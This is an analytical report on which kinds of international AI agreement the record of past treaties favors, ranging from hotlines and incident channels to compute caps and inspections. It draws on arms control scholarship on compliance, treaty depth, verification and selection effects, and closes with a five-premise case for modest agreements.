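# Which Kinds of International AI Agreement Does the History of Successful Regimes Favor?

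## The kinds of agreement states can make about a technology

An international agreement on a dangerous technology is a commitment between governments about how they will build, use, sell or disclose it. Most of the historical record concerns weapons. In *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. Her count includes Cold War missile treaties, demilitarized zones and the terms that victors impose on the defeated.

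Governments and researchers now look to that record and to civilian precedents for guidance on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists arms treaties, the UN's aviation agency, the climate science panel and the physics laboratory CERN among the examples scholars have drawn on. The resulting proposals vary widely in ambition. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). At the ambitious end, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft treaty text under which major governments would stop anyone from building AI that far outperforms people.

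### Regimes, treaties and looser commitments

Political scientists use "regime" to mean the rules, procedures and bodies through which states govern one issue, whether or not a treaty binds them. Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982) gave the standard definition, "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures" around which states' expectations converge in one area. For nuclear weapons, the belief that more nuclear states would make war more likely is a principle. The obligation of states without the bomb not to acquire it is a norm, the requirement to declare nuclear material is a rule, and the way the parties meet and decide is a procedure.

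Krasner notes that agreements are often one-off bargains, while regimes exist to make such bargains easier and should outlast small shifts in power or interest. But in the same 1982 volume, Susan Strange argued that these arrangements collapse easily once bargaining power or perceived interests change, and Robert Jervis pointed out that few regimes exist in security, where one state's gain often comes close to being another's loss. Both doubts apply to AI, since the states that would have to agree are competing for an advantage.

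Agreements also differ in legal form. A treaty is a written agreement under international law, which brings a duty to observe its terms, responsibility for breaches, and remedies such as reparations or countermeasures (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway 2023, *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*). A political commitment is also a mutual promise about future behavior, but its force is political or moral rather than legal (Hollis 2020, *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*). Nonbinding instruments may still carry significant moral and political incentives to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*.

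In an informal arrangement, governments meet regularly and align their national policies, and each acts through its own laws. Lawyers often use the term to mean a political commitment, but this report uses it only for this looser form of cooperation. The Australia Group, whose members coordinate export licensing to keep materials away from chemical and biological weapons programs, describes itself as an informal arrangement without legally binding obligations.

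Bradley and his coauthors say that a nonbinding agreement can impose deep obligations and have enforcement mechanisms. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran strictly limited Iranian uranium enrichment, yet the United States regarded it as nonbinding (Iran insisted it was binding). American presidents also have a practical reason to prefer nonbinding agreements, because a treaty in the US constitutional sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The Clinton administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, while the first Trump administration sent five in three and a half years. When Congress asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the Iran deal was not a treaty, he answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore." A US treaty on AI would probably face the same obstacle, whatever its content.

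### Eight kinds of agreement

In four kinds of agreement, states mainly talk, notify, share or standardize. Confidence-building measures make a state's intentions or activities clearer to a rival without limiting its forces. The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Incident notification is a duty or practice of promptly telling other states about an accident that may affect them, as in the nuclear accident convention that states adopted in 1986 after Chernobyl. In joint science, states pool research or the assessment of it. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments and leaves policy to them. Standards are common technical rules, such as those the International Civil Aviation Organization writes for air travel.

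The other four place tighter limits on what a state may do or help others do. An inspection agency sends its own staff to check on states, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear sites. A supplier group, such as the Australia Group, is an informal club of producing states that coordinate their export controls. Bans forbid a capability outright, while nonproliferation bargains deny it to most states in return for something else. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons forgo them in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Numerical caps allow a capability up to a set amount, as the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe did for tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

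A cap on AI would probably apply to compute, the processing power that developers use to train or run models. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a limit on the compute used to train a single AI, which the parties would raise in steps as they met agreed conditions. Raising the limit high enough would effectively end the agreement.

Real agreements often combine these kinds, as the NPT does by relying on IAEA inspectors. *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review, divides the field differently, sorting 49 proposals for new AI bodies by function into seven models, including building scientific consensus, enforcing restrictions and distributing benefits.

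A simpler division is between modest and ambitious agreements. In a modest agreement, states agree to talk, notify, share or standardize, but not to give up a capability. An ambitious agreement bans or caps a capability, or gives an international body power over it. Supplier groups are hard to classify. Their members keep everything they have and only refuse to sell some of it, so the agreement is modest for them but can be severe for a state outside the group.

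### Constraint and disclosure

"Modest" and "ambitious" each cover two different demands: how much an agreement constrains a state and how much it requires the state to reveal. The placements below are rough because agreements vary a good deal within each kind.

| Kind of agreement | How much it constrains a state | How much a state must reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hotlines and other confidence-building measures | Little | Almost nothing for a hotline; much more where the measure includes visits or overflights |
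| Incident notification | Little | The accident and its likely effects |
| Joint science | Little | Whatever research the state chooses to share |
| Standards | Moderately, where products or practices must change | Some technical detail |
| Inspection agencies | As much as the rules they check | A great deal, including sites and records |
| Supplier groups | Moderately, through lost sales | Export licensing practice, to other members |
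| Bans and nonproliferation bargains | Heavily | From almost nothing to regular inspection |
| Numerical caps | Heavily | Usually a great deal, since someone must count |

The Open Skies Treaty shows that states can agree to reveal a great deal about their militaries without giving up any weapons or restricting their military activity. NATO members and former Warsaw Pact states signed it in 1992, and it let each party fly unarmed aircraft with cameras and other sensors over the others' territory. The observing state gave 72 hours' notice and chose the route, which could cross almost any part of the country, including military bases and missile sites. Other parties could buy the photographs. The parties had made 836 flights by December 2011, according to *Open Skies*, an account by the OSCE, the European security organization that hosted the treaty's meetings. The United States left the treaty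 in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

States can also agree to a total ban without a formal system for verifying it. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* describes the convention, which has 189 member states, as the first disarmament treaty among many countries to outlaw a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. But according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the treaty has no formal verification regime, so the parties' laboratories are not routinely inspected under it.

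In most arms control, though, the demands conflict. A state that gives up a weapon wants to know that its rival has done the same. Vaynman points out that monitoring takes money and equipment and can also expose weaknesses that an adversary could exploit in a later war. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) regard the main obstacle to arms control as the need for monitoring that shows enough to prove compliance but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. If they are right, a government may reject an otherwise acceptable limit because it cannot accept the inspections. The same government might welcome a hotline, which needs hardly any inspection.

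### What is particular about frontier AI

Several features of frontier AI affect how much an agreement could constrain and how much it would have to reveal.

Civilian and military users rely on the same AI systems. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that promotes adoption. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), it also orders the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. A cap on such products would therefore affect both commerce and defense. Inspectors examining a commercial model might learn about its military uses, which is the kind of exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe.

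There are few leading AI developers, and most are in the United States or China. Tanner and colleagues cite figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI showing that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. The US government's AI testing center has evaluation agreements with only five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). Finke, citing an estimate by Emberson, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The two governments could settle much of the matter between themselves, but they are also each other's main competitor.

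Frontier development also depends on large computing sites, which inspectors can physically examine. Finke cites Epoch AI, a research group, as reporting that the fastest gigawatt-scale data center is planned to take 12 months to build and that the fastest frontier facility so far took about four. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes one proposed US-Chinese pause in which inspectors would count chips and audit data centers. Inspectors would also need evidence of what the chips were doing, because the same chips can serve customers, train a stronger model or run safety research.

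The software is much harder to control than the buildings. A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it and run it on suitable hardware. Ideas also spread. Gan models a follower, six months behind the leader, that advances through its own research and by absorbing what the leader has learned. Absorption closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, and at the start it supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. Gan fitted these numbers to an illustrative scenario rather than measuring them, but the mechanism matters for any agreement that tries to keep a capability in a few hands.

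Finally, the technology changes fast. Tanner and colleagues report the UN panel's finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Open Skies took almost ten years to go from signature to entry into force. Even at the slower rate, the length of tasks agents can handle would double more than sixteen times in that period.

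Gan's model shows how growth in computing power could undermine an agreement that both sides were keeping. If the leader and the follower both pause while installed compute keeps doubling every six months, a follower that secretly restarted would catch up faster the longer it had waited. The time it would need to reach the leader's frozen position falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years. As the leader's time to react shrinks, deterring a secret restart takes more monitoring, which eventually costs more than one of the countries gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out the agreement from the beginning. These dates depend on assumed payoffs and growth rates and are not forecasts, but they suggest that an AI limit may need frequent revision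 in a way that a limit on tanks did not.

### Three senses of "favor"

Features like these make a modest agreement look like the natural place to start, and many of the regimes that people remember as successes required little of their members. Whether those successes favor modest agreements on AI depends on what "favor" means. It could mean that states are more likely to sign such agreements, that they are more likely to comply with them, or that the agreements are more likely to reduce the danger that prompted them. Agreements that require little are easy to comply with, and neither signatures nor good compliance can establish that an agreement reduces the danger. A notification channel could open within months and work exactly as its founders intended without lowering the risk of a catastrophe, while a ban that some parties violate could still prevent a good deal of harm.

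## What it means for an agreement to succeed

People call an international agreement a success for four reasons: states concluded it, they complied with it, they changed their behavior because of it, or the danger it addressed became smaller. The first two are fairly easy to observe. The third requires an estimate of what states would have done without the agreement, and the fourth also depends on whether the new behavior was the right remedy. When the United States and China agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents, they achieved only the first kind of success.

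The international whaling convention passed the first two tests and still failed. Its members fully complied with its commission's quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high, as Chayes and Chayes note in *On Compliance* (1993). They still treat compliance as a fair first approximation of effectiveness, since states usually write treaties to produce behavior they expect to help. That expectation is weaker for frontier AI, because researchers disagree about which limits or practices would prevent a catastrophe.

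### A treaty kept and a treaty broken

The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms, usually called SALT I, froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles. The United States was not building any more launchers, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had under construction. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom point out in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that both sides could add missiles on submarines and keep improving their existing weapons.

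The two governments largely kept to SALT I, though they pushed its limits. For example, the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos during modification work, despite a promise not to hide such work from Soviet monitoring. The agreement therefore did well on the first two tests, but it changed little about what either side built. It may still have had some value, since, according to Chayes and Chayes, US defense officials repeatedly testified during the Cold War that arms treaties gave them the predictability they needed for planning.

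The NPT has a worse compliance record but may have had a much larger effect. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* lists Libya, Iran, Syria, North Korea and Iraq as members that tried to cheat. After the 1991 Gulf War, arms control experts concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first nuclear test. North Korea left the treaty and later tested a weapon, in 2006.

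In 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, although dozens could build them, and no state has produced one while subject to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and its inspections. Kennedy's warning doesn't show what would have happened without the NPT, so the comparison proves little by itself. Still, the treaty could have had a large effect on most of its more than 190 members even though a handful cheated. It is harder to establish whether that effect also lowered the risk of nuclear war.

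### Compliance and depth

Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to keep their treaties. They concede that nobody can prove this statistically, since it is unclear how a count would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They find the assumption plausible partly because officials have little time to reassess the pros and cons of every rule, so they usually follow the one that exists. Governments also shape treaties to suit their interests before they sign, and they feel some obligation to obey the law.

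Chayes and Chayes think that when a state falls short of its obligations, deliberate cheating is seldom the cause. Sometimes the text is ambiguous. The treaty limiting missile defenses allowed certain radars only on the periphery of a country's territory, and the Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometers from its border, which may or may not have complied. (They accept that a later radar at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometers from the nearest border, was a violation.) Sometimes a state lacks the capacity to do what it promised. A government that agrees to cut sulfur dioxide has to pass laws, write detailed regulations and then enforce them on power stations and drivers. An AI agreement would raise the same difficulty, because private companies build most frontier models. And some treaties require changes that take years, during which a state may appear to be in breach.

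If these are the usual causes of noncompliance, punishment will mostly not help. Chayes and Chayes and like-minded scholars instead favor better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. They also think a treaty needs only an overall level of compliance that is "acceptable" given the interests it protects.

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance with treaties is generally good, but they doubt that this shows enforcement to be unnecessary, as what they call the managerial school claims. They compare treaties to school concerts. A school board member counts the mistakes made by orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music.

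States choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect the parties to break repeatedly. A high compliance rate could therefore mean that states will keep any agreement they sign, or that they sign only those that are easy to keep. Telling these apart requires knowing the agreement's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

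Downs and colleagues argue that deeper agreements need more enforcement. Their argument applies when every state gains if all hold back, but each would gain even more by cheating while the others hold back. As such an agreement deepens, the benefit of keeping it rises, but the temptation to cheat rises faster. To deter cheating, the threatened punishment must be at least as large as the gain from cheating. The other parties can punish a cheat without a court, by retaliating or ending their cooperation.

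In one model, two countries would each charge a 100 percent tariff if they had no treaty. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5 percent holds if a violation ends cooperation for two periods. Deeper cuts require longer punishments, and even a threat to end cooperation forever cannot support a cut of more than 37.19 percent. The exact figures depend on assumed payoffs and a 5 percent interest rate, but the general pattern does not depend on anything specific to tariffs.

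The history of trade rules roughly fits this argument. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used formal sanctions only once. When governments agreed to deeper trade commitments in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, whose rules allow retaliation unless every member opposes it.

Downs and colleagues describe the Washington Naval Treaty, which came into force in 1923 and limited warships, as both the most ambitious arms control agreement ever formulated and the one with the most compliance problems. The treaty let the United States convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two of the resulting ships were closer to 36,000. Japan's violations were serious and often secret. The treaty did not define "naval base", which may account for some of Japan's fortifications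 in the Pacific, but vague wording hardly explains ships that were much heavier than their governments announced.

The treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic arms (START) fit the theory less well, because they required deep cuts at the end of the Cold War without providing for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that these agreements may be shallower than they look, since the usual measure of depth compares them with the arms production of a Soviet system that no longer existed. They may be right, but this reply makes their theory hard to refute. Whenever a deep agreement holds without enforcement, a defender can say that circumstances had changed and that it was not really deep. Downs and colleagues also acknowledge that new technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement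 combined.

The history of oil tanker rules gives some support to both sides. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, with little success. Then they required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. The managerial school credits a rule that inspectors could easily check, while Downs and colleagues emphasize that a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both features were probably necessary. An AI agreement could copy this design by regulating the equipment in data centers rather than what developers do with it, provided that the danger depended enough on that equipment.

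Depth is especially hard to judge for AI. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough baselines, the situation when states sign and the trend before then. These soon diverge when a technology is growing fast. If installed compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model of a pause, then after two years a freeze would hold states to a sixteenth of the compute they would have had on the earlier trend. The kind of freeze that was shallow for missile launchers in 1972 could therefore be very deep for AI, and the temptation to cheat would be correspondingly large. A cap set above every developer's plans would have no effect, even though everyone would comply with it.

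### What pooled treaty studies found

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues tried to measure behavior and outcomes directly in a 2022 review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman, writing for Democracy Without Borders, says the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that about 82 of these gave enough detail to pool their results and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

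To compare studies that measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labor, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, which expresses how far an estimate lies from zero relative to its uncertainty. A z-statistic is better at showing whether a treaty had a detectable effect than how large the effect was.

Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime affairs and security did not measurably do so on average. Poirier and Hoffman add in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that some of these treaties may have failed, while others have had too few rigorous studies to show a benefit.

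The review also compared design choices, including enforcement, complaint procedures, oversight and transparency. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, according to Nautilus, which fits poorly with a simple version of the argument that Downs and colleagues make. Smaller negotiating groups also seemed to do better, perhaps because a large group has to weaken its text to satisfy everyone. That finding is mildly encouraging for frontier AI, because two countries hold most of the computing power.

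Effects were largest when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing rather than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiation may influence governments more than the later legal process. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed because they were already changing their policies.

The review is weak evidence about arms control, and weaker still about AI. It covers only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes SALT I, every other purely American-Soviet agreement, and any bilateral deal between the United States and China. Security was also not an initial focus of the project, whose published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists environment, finance, health, human rights, humanitarianism and trade as examples of fields to compare.

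The review's results on enforcement and transparency also need careful interpretation. It defines enforcement as a specific sanction that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose. Rivals in arms control usually enforce agreements themselves, by rearming or walking away, and they need information to do it. Transparency might therefore achieve little in a human rights treaty that nobody is prepared to enforce, yet be essential between two military competitors. The review gives good reason to doubt that a treaty signed by most of the world would control AI merely by existing, but it does not establish that inspections would be useless.

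### How much oversight arms control agreements have

A more recent count, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, covers only arms control. It sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their level of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has access rights and can confirm what states report. At the next, states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports. Below that, the parties can raise concerns with each other but have no binding procedure, and at the lowest level there is no oversight. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements were at the lowest level, more than at any other.

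Wan and colleagues also found that states concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026. They infer that states accept verification when they have some mutual trust and feel highly vulnerable to each other. This is plausible, but it rests on when the agreements appeared rather than on a test against other explanations.

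The analysis, published in September 2026, came from a two-day research sprint that Uppsala University held in April, so its categories are best treated as preliminary. The top category is particularly uncertain. Wan and colleagues list the SALT talks as an achievement of independent inspection, but under SALT I each side relied on its own technical means of observation, and no outside body had access to either side's sites.

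The figures also describe how states designed their agreements, not how well those agreements worked. Wan and colleagues call the lack of oversight a fragile political choice, and for a weapons ban it may well be. But some agreements may not need oversight, such as a hotline, which involves almost nothing to inspect. The absence of new verified agreements in the 2000s also does not show that verification had stopped working, because some older inspection systems continued and states may have been concluding fewer agreements of any kind. It does suggest that governments have little recent practice negotiating the kind of inspections that a cap on AI would need.

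### The selection problem

The concert story is about how states choose the content of an agreement. States also choose whether to join, which makes it hard to tell what effect membership has.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* uses three hypothetical kinds of NPT member to explain why the treaty's effect is hard to measure. Some countries never wanted nuclear weapons and joined for the civilian technology and the good reputation. They complied perfectly, but the treaty did not change their plans. Others wanted the bomb but joined under pressure, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then held them back. In a third group, new leaders regretted a predecessor's decision to join but feared that leaving would reveal their intentions. Researchers cannot easily tell these groups apart, because any government that secretly wants a weapon has good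 reason to deny it.

Of 13 statistical studies of the NPT, six found an association with less proliferation, and the others found mixed results or no significant relationship. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to reduce the selection problem by comparing members with similar nonmembers, accounting for how likely each country was to ratify. They estimated that a nonmember had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against 1.14 percent for a member. Governments' hidden intentions could still explain part of this difference, but CSIS reports that unmeasured factors would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. This is fairly good evidence that a demanding treaty changed behavior even though some members broke it.

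Political scientists have had the same argument about the International Monetary Fund, whose members promise under Article VIII of its founding treaty not to restrict ordinary payments abroad. Earlier research had found that countries that accepted the article tended to comply. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) asked whether they complied because of the legal commitment or because of the conditions that had led them to accept it. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to von Stein, accepts that this kind of selection is a real problem but disputes the statistical method. It argues that a treaty can attract states already inclined to comply and also hold them to their promise later. The NPT may well have had both effects.

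Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. In the review by Hoffman's team, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child appeared to do the most harm, including increasing child labor. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them. If so, part of the apparent harm may reflect which governments joined. A lenient AI agreement could attract members in the same way, and the number of signatories would then be a poor measure of how many intended to change anything.

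Modest agreements, though, usually look more successful than they are, because negotiators can remove any terms the parties might not keep. Downs and colleagues describe an antipollution plan for the Mediterranean that governments agreed on only after dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping. Pollution then increased. The stricter plan they might have adopted has no compliance record, so the history of surviving agreements cannot show how it would have fared with serious enforcement.

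## The conditions for success and the argument for modest agreements

Scholars have compared past attempts to control weapons to find out what the successful ones had in common. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) is one of the fullest comparisons, written with military uses of AI in mind. It draws on earlier lists by Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both found that states are especially reluctant to give up a weapon that does something no other weapon can. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) is a shorter, updated version.

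Both works count an attempt as successful if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used. An agreement can pass this test even if states sometimes violated it or it restrained them for only part of the time it existed.

### Wanting restraint and being able to keep it

States first have to want an agreement. According to Scharre and Lamberth, a government weighs a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", meaning the suffering it causes, its danger to civilians, or its potential to upset the political order or start an arms race. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical weapons but uniquely effective, so nuclear disarmament remains out of reach while most states have stopped using chemical weapons. Governments could accept a ban on permanently blinding lasers partly because it let them keep lasers that temporarily dazzle an enemy.

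Fear of retaliation helps sustain restraint. Early in the Second World War, Hitler held back from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to bomb German cities in return.

Even an agreement that states want can prove unworkable. Scharre and Lamberth identify four conditions that make one feasible:

- States need a clear line between what they may and may not do. The 1899 ban on poison gas covered only gas in projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters in the First World War without technically breaking it.
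- They must be able to comply in practice. Maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship. Germany tried to do this at first, but it left submarines vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships.
- They need some way to check on each other, although satellites or spies may be enough.
- The agreement should depend on as few states as possible. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded many arms treaties despite their hostility, partly because only two governments had to agree.

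Earlier agreements on similar weapons also seem to help new ones succeed. An agreement's legal status seems to matter little, since states have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings. The conditions for success change over time. The treaties limiting missile defenses and banning intermediate-range missiles worked during the Cold War but collapsed afterwards.

The evidence consists of case studies and a table of 44 attempts, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Six of the 44 failed, three were short-lived, and one, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, collapsed. The outcomes of three ancient rules are unknown. The other 31 had at least some success, according to the table.

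These figures are less informative than they look. The table gives each attempt's legal status, type, motive and outcome, but not whether it met the conditions, so readers cannot count how often failed attempts also met them. Several entries, such as a medieval church ban on crossbows and the Japanese government's control of gunsmiths from 1607, are not agreements between states. The table also codes the strategic arms agreements from SALT I to New START as a single successful entry, although SALT I changed little about what either side built.

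### Telling military uses from civilian ones

Some technologies are much harder to check than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains this with two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, which depends on whether the two look different, whether states develop and deploy them differently, and how fast a state could convert civilian equipment into a weapon. The second is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If a technology is widely used, an inspector checking one weapon may learn about many others.

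| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects (long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreements possible with little or no inspection (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements possible with intrusive inspection (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone" with the worst prospects (cyber weapons, recent drones) |

Satellites show how a technology can end up in the dead zone. Early satellites did a few specialized jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. From the 1970s, armed forces and businesses relied on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with one to repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union wanted to include the US Space Shuttle, which Washington regarded as civilian. The Reagan administration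 concluded that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could create an unacceptable security risk.

Vaynman and Volpe chose their cases more systematically than Scharre and Lamberth did. They tried to include every technology that modern states have used as a distinct weapon or weapon platform, and checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. This gave them 24 technologies, which they split into 29 episodes because some changed category. They judge that 23 episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. The only agreement in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which was unverified.

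They conclude that efforts to control AI will face insurmountable challenges, because military AI will probably be hard to distinguish from civilian AI. But AI is not one of the 24 technologies they studied. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, as much military AI probably does. They are therefore extrapolating, which is reasonable for AI in general but less persuasive for the large computing sites that train frontier models.

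### How much monitoring is enough

Coe and Vaynman model the underlying problem with two states, one that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. The monitoring state needs a high enough chance of detecting a violation to deter cheating. The chance it needs rises with how much the other state would gain by cheating and how quickly it could cheat. For example, limiting a country to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden weapons would matter less.

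Monitoring also has a maximum, beyond which the watching state learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If the minimum exceeds this maximum, no agreement is possible. The model implies that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq in the 1990s is the clearest example. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden his weapons programs. But that office also protected him, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq obstructed inspections even after it had suspended its programs, and the United States took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was still hiding weapons.

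The trade-off also affects which weapons states limit. Between the world wars, governments could follow the construction of large warships through spies and the press, so they capped these ships without inspections. Britain resisted inspections of other forces, partly because they would have revealed its low stocks of war material.

This illustration uses invented numbers and simplifies the model by treating exposure as a loss to the state under observation. Suppose the state gains 40 if it breaks a cap on computing power undetected, but loses 60 if its rival detects the breach. If *p* is the chance of detection, cheating brings no expected gain when 60*p* is at least 40(1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least 0.4. If another agreement only requires states to report accidents, and hiding one gains 5, the same penalty requires *p* to be at least 5/65, or about 0.08.

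Now suppose exposure reduces the state's payoff by 50 times *p*. Before that reduction, the cap is worth 15 to the state and the reporting agreement is worth 5.

| | Cap on computing power | Accident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from undetected cheating | 40 | 5 |
| Loss if detected | 60 | 60 |
| Chance of detection needed | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Cost of exposure | 20 | About 4 |
| Value before that cost | 15 | 5 |
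| Net value | −5 | About 1 |

The state accepts accident reporting and rejects the cap, although the cap would be worth three times as much if monitoring exposed nothing. If better technology halved the harm from exposure, the cap would have a net value of 5 and accident reporting about 3. The state would then accept either agreement but gain more from the cap.

The result also depends on the penalty. Rivals may punish a hidden accident less severely than a broken cap. If the loss from detection fell in proportion to the gain, from 60 to 7.5, accident reporting would also need a detection chance of 0.4. The loss from exposure would then be 20, and the state would reject this agreement too.

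Real governments do not know these numbers. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

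### The argument in five premises

These findings suggest an argument for modest agreements on AI:

1. Certain conditions make an international agreement more likely to succeed.
2. Frontier AI now lacks several of those conditions.
3. Modest agreements need fewer of them than ambitious agreements do.
4. States are therefore more likely to conclude and keep modest agreements.
5. Modest agreements are worth having, either for their own sake or as first steps.

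Lamberth and Scharre come close to this argument when they recommend starting with "low hanging fruit", such as rules for encounters between autonomous ships, to build habits of cooperation.

### How reliable the conditions are

The obvious objection to premise 1 is that the cases are few and differ widely. Many of Scharre and Lamberth's examples concern the use of weapons in war, when the pressure to break a rule is greatest, whereas an agreement on frontier AI would mostly govern development in peacetime.

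Their conditions are also flexible enough to explain almost any outcome. They find that simple, complete bans usually do better than complicated rules, but the American-Soviet missile treaties were complicated and still succeeded. They explain this by noting that only two states had to agree and that the treaties applied in peacetime. This explanation is plausible and encouraging for a detailed agreement between the United States and China, but with so many conditions, one will usually fit whatever happened.

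Even a close comparison can leave the cause unclear. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but concluded SALT I in 1972, and several changes in between may have contributed. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which let each side monitor the other without inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on Soviet missiles becoming easier to distinguish from space rockets. The two used the same boosters and launch facilities in the early 1960s, but by the early 1970s they looked different and the missiles were in hardened silos. Vaynman and Volpe also acknowledge that the Cuban missile crisis and the growing equality of the two arsenals made both sides keener on a deal.

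*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study from the research organization RAND, provides a partial check on the lessons drawn from weapons by comparing nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer finds that physical assets are far easier to govern than nonphysical ones such as software and knowledge, which supports the emphasis on verification. He also stresses lasting consensus on norms and cooperation between governments and companies. The lists drawn from weapons give these less attention, which is a serious gap because companies build most frontier AI.

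The check is not independent, since Vermeer chose the four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. His definition of a governance failure is also narrow. It requires a breach of existing controls, so it excludes cases where everyone followed the rules but the rules were too weak to prevent harm.

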